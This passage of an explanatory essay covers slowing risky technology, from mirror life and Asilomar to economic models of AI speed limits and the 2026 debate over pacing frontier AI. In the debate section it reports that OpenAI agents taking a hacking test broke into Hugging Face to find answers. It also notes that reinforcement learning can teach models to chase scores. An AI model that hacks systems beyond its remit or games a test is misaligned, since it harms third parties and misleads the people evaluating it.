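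Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The recommendation is not binding, so restraint depends mostly on scientists and their funders. The hardest disagreement has been about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission still thought it too early to include mirror life among its global threats.

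Genetic engineering is the usual comparison. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments of this kind. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, including weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

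In both cases, people who wanted to do the research raised the alarm. But the biologists of 1974 gave up about seven months of work that was already possible, and could then proceed carefully and learn from small mistakes. Adamala and her colleagues want scientists to stop years before they have anything to test, perhaps permanently, because there might be no recovering from the first mistake. So Asilomar is weak evidence that scientists will give up something valuable. Stopping mirror life research would require more restraint, but it is easier because few laboratories could attempt the work and much of the benefit is available without it.

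### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Most technologies offer too much to give up, so people have to decide how fast to go while they find out how dangerous a technology is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a company that can learn about a technology either by using it on a larger scale or by waiting. Expanding its use is risky because nobody can reverse the expansion in the model, but waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is keener to go ahead, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm than society does.

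Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps the technology's scale and revises the cap as she learns. She sets the cap by working out what she would do if she ran the company with only the information she has. For example, she might allow a trial in one city this year and a national launch next year if no harm appears. The company can always go more slowly than the cap allows.

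Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive limit. If the company has no private information, the regulator can't improve on the path she would choose herself. If the company has private information and stays below the limit, it must have learned something discouraging. Because the company is keener than society to push ahead, anything that makes it hold back would make society want to hold back too. They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive limit leaves the regulator with no reason to abandon it later.

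The cap that provides this guarantee also stops a company that privately knows its technology is safe. The best achievable worst-case outcome may still be bad, and the theorem doesn't determine what the limit should be for any real technology. The model also assumes a single company whose progress the regulator can measure and cap, which is a poor fit for AI.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, examines whether a government could promise to limit both the danger from AI and the delay in developing it. The ceiling is a maximum monthly hazard rate, and the deadline is the longest delay before a foreign rival catches up. Whether both promises are possible depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody knows.

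Gan's scenario covers the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts. If development proceeds at full speed, people have a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI in that period. Gan looks for a policy that keeps the whole industry's hazard rate at or below about 5 percent a month and delays no milestone by more than 12 months. With no safety research, the hazard from just running the final system would be 57 times that ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months available (the original 18 plus the 12 months of allowed delay). If safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

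One policy that can keep them is for the company to use all its computing power for safety research for a year, then develop AI on the original schedule. Because computing power doubles every six months, the company then needs only an eighth of its capacity to develop AI, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent.

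Under the plan, customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. They would get no service for the first 30 months, and the percentage is low only because later services are worth much more. Stronger evidence that safety research works would reduce the loss. If the government knew that this research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

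All these results are based on judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent both come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match another of the project's guesses. Many forecasters think the danger is much lower, but the proportional reduction doesn't depend much on the starting figure. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the same plan would leave a risk of under 2 percent. The reduction does depend on whether lessons from early systems still protect people from much stronger ones. If they don't, a year of safety research at the start could achieve far less.

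### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence from the point of view of people already alive. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today would otherwise die of something. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

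That figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either if the technology is getting safer. Roughly 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If the risk from launching is 20 percent, a year's delay lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by about 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6 percentage points. On this simple view, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it would reduce the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points.

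Bostrom's fuller models account for quality of life and for people who care less about the distant future. With many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. A late pause is valuable because researchers can study the actual system. But it also comes when the temptation to go ahead is strongest, and Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

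This conclusion differs sharply from his argument that delay hardly matters compared with safety, mainly because of whose lives count. If future generations matter as much as people alive today, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a much longer wait. Even if only people alive today count, the conclusion depends on superintelligence extending life enormously. If it added only ten years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 20 percent.

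### The debate of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

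In September, Amodei (2026) did call for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents were taking a test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the answers.

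Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

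On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed, among other measures, that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, which would directly slow the feedback loop. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller experiments continued. Because Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as three months would have at the old pace. This is a real sacrifice, but much less than the year or two Amodei wants.

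OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limits as people got better at controlling AI, but would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model that is effectively choosing among ten equally likely words has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

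Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning after the main training can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of text. The figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
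|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can't compare the levels directly because each company measures loss on its own data. These are strong objections to using loss alone, which OpenAI didn't propose. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies.

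### Rivals and inspectors

A company that slows down alone may just fall behind. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that race and three that follow a common rule. The common rule lengthens the transition from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan built the racing speed into the model, so only the coordinated figures are results. Restraint by one company achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

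Competition between countries is harder to control. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips during any slowdown, which makes it easier for Beijing to see the proposal as a way to hold China back.

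Even a sincere agreement to pause could weaken with time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a country six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas. But if both countries pause while their computing power keeps growing, a secret programme could close the gap faster. After two years, it would need less than six months, leaving the other side little time to respond. In this example, the agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, still short of the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, while doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. These durations depend on what Gan assumes each country would gain from cheating, but growing computing power would shorten the warning time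 under many other assumptions too.

Inspectors could count chips and audit data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity. This would be much less intrusive than Bostrom's idea of recording everything everyone does. But as methods improve, training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家, so a rule that applied only above that level would not cover them. If small machines could eventually train dangerous systems, inspectors would have to examine more and more private computers, and the objections to mass surveillance would apply in full.

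Evaluators inside companies can learn things that chip counts don't reveal, but they need to be independent. The American Conservative complains that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A public agency or an industry-wide levy could fund evaluators without making them depend on the company they inspect.

### Cartels and delayed cures

Customers normally lose when competitors agree to develop their products more slowly, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Miller reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss joint limits. The American Conservative argues that the result would be a cartel, because only large companies could afford to comply with the rules, and that open-source developers might suffer most. Setting the limits publicly by law would avoid a private agreement among the companies,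 and exempting small models would spare most newcomers. Neither measure would help a small company that built a very powerful system, but exempting such a company would be dangerous.

Slower progress may also lead to more deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that having more advanced AI a year sooner would save one in twenty of the roughly 62 million people who die each year, or about 3 million people. Raising the chance of extinction by 0.04 percentage points would cause about the same number of expected deaths among people alive today. A year's delay that reduced the risk by more than that would save lives on balance, even without counting future generations. If the companies didn't use the year to make AI safer, the delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths without reducing the risk.
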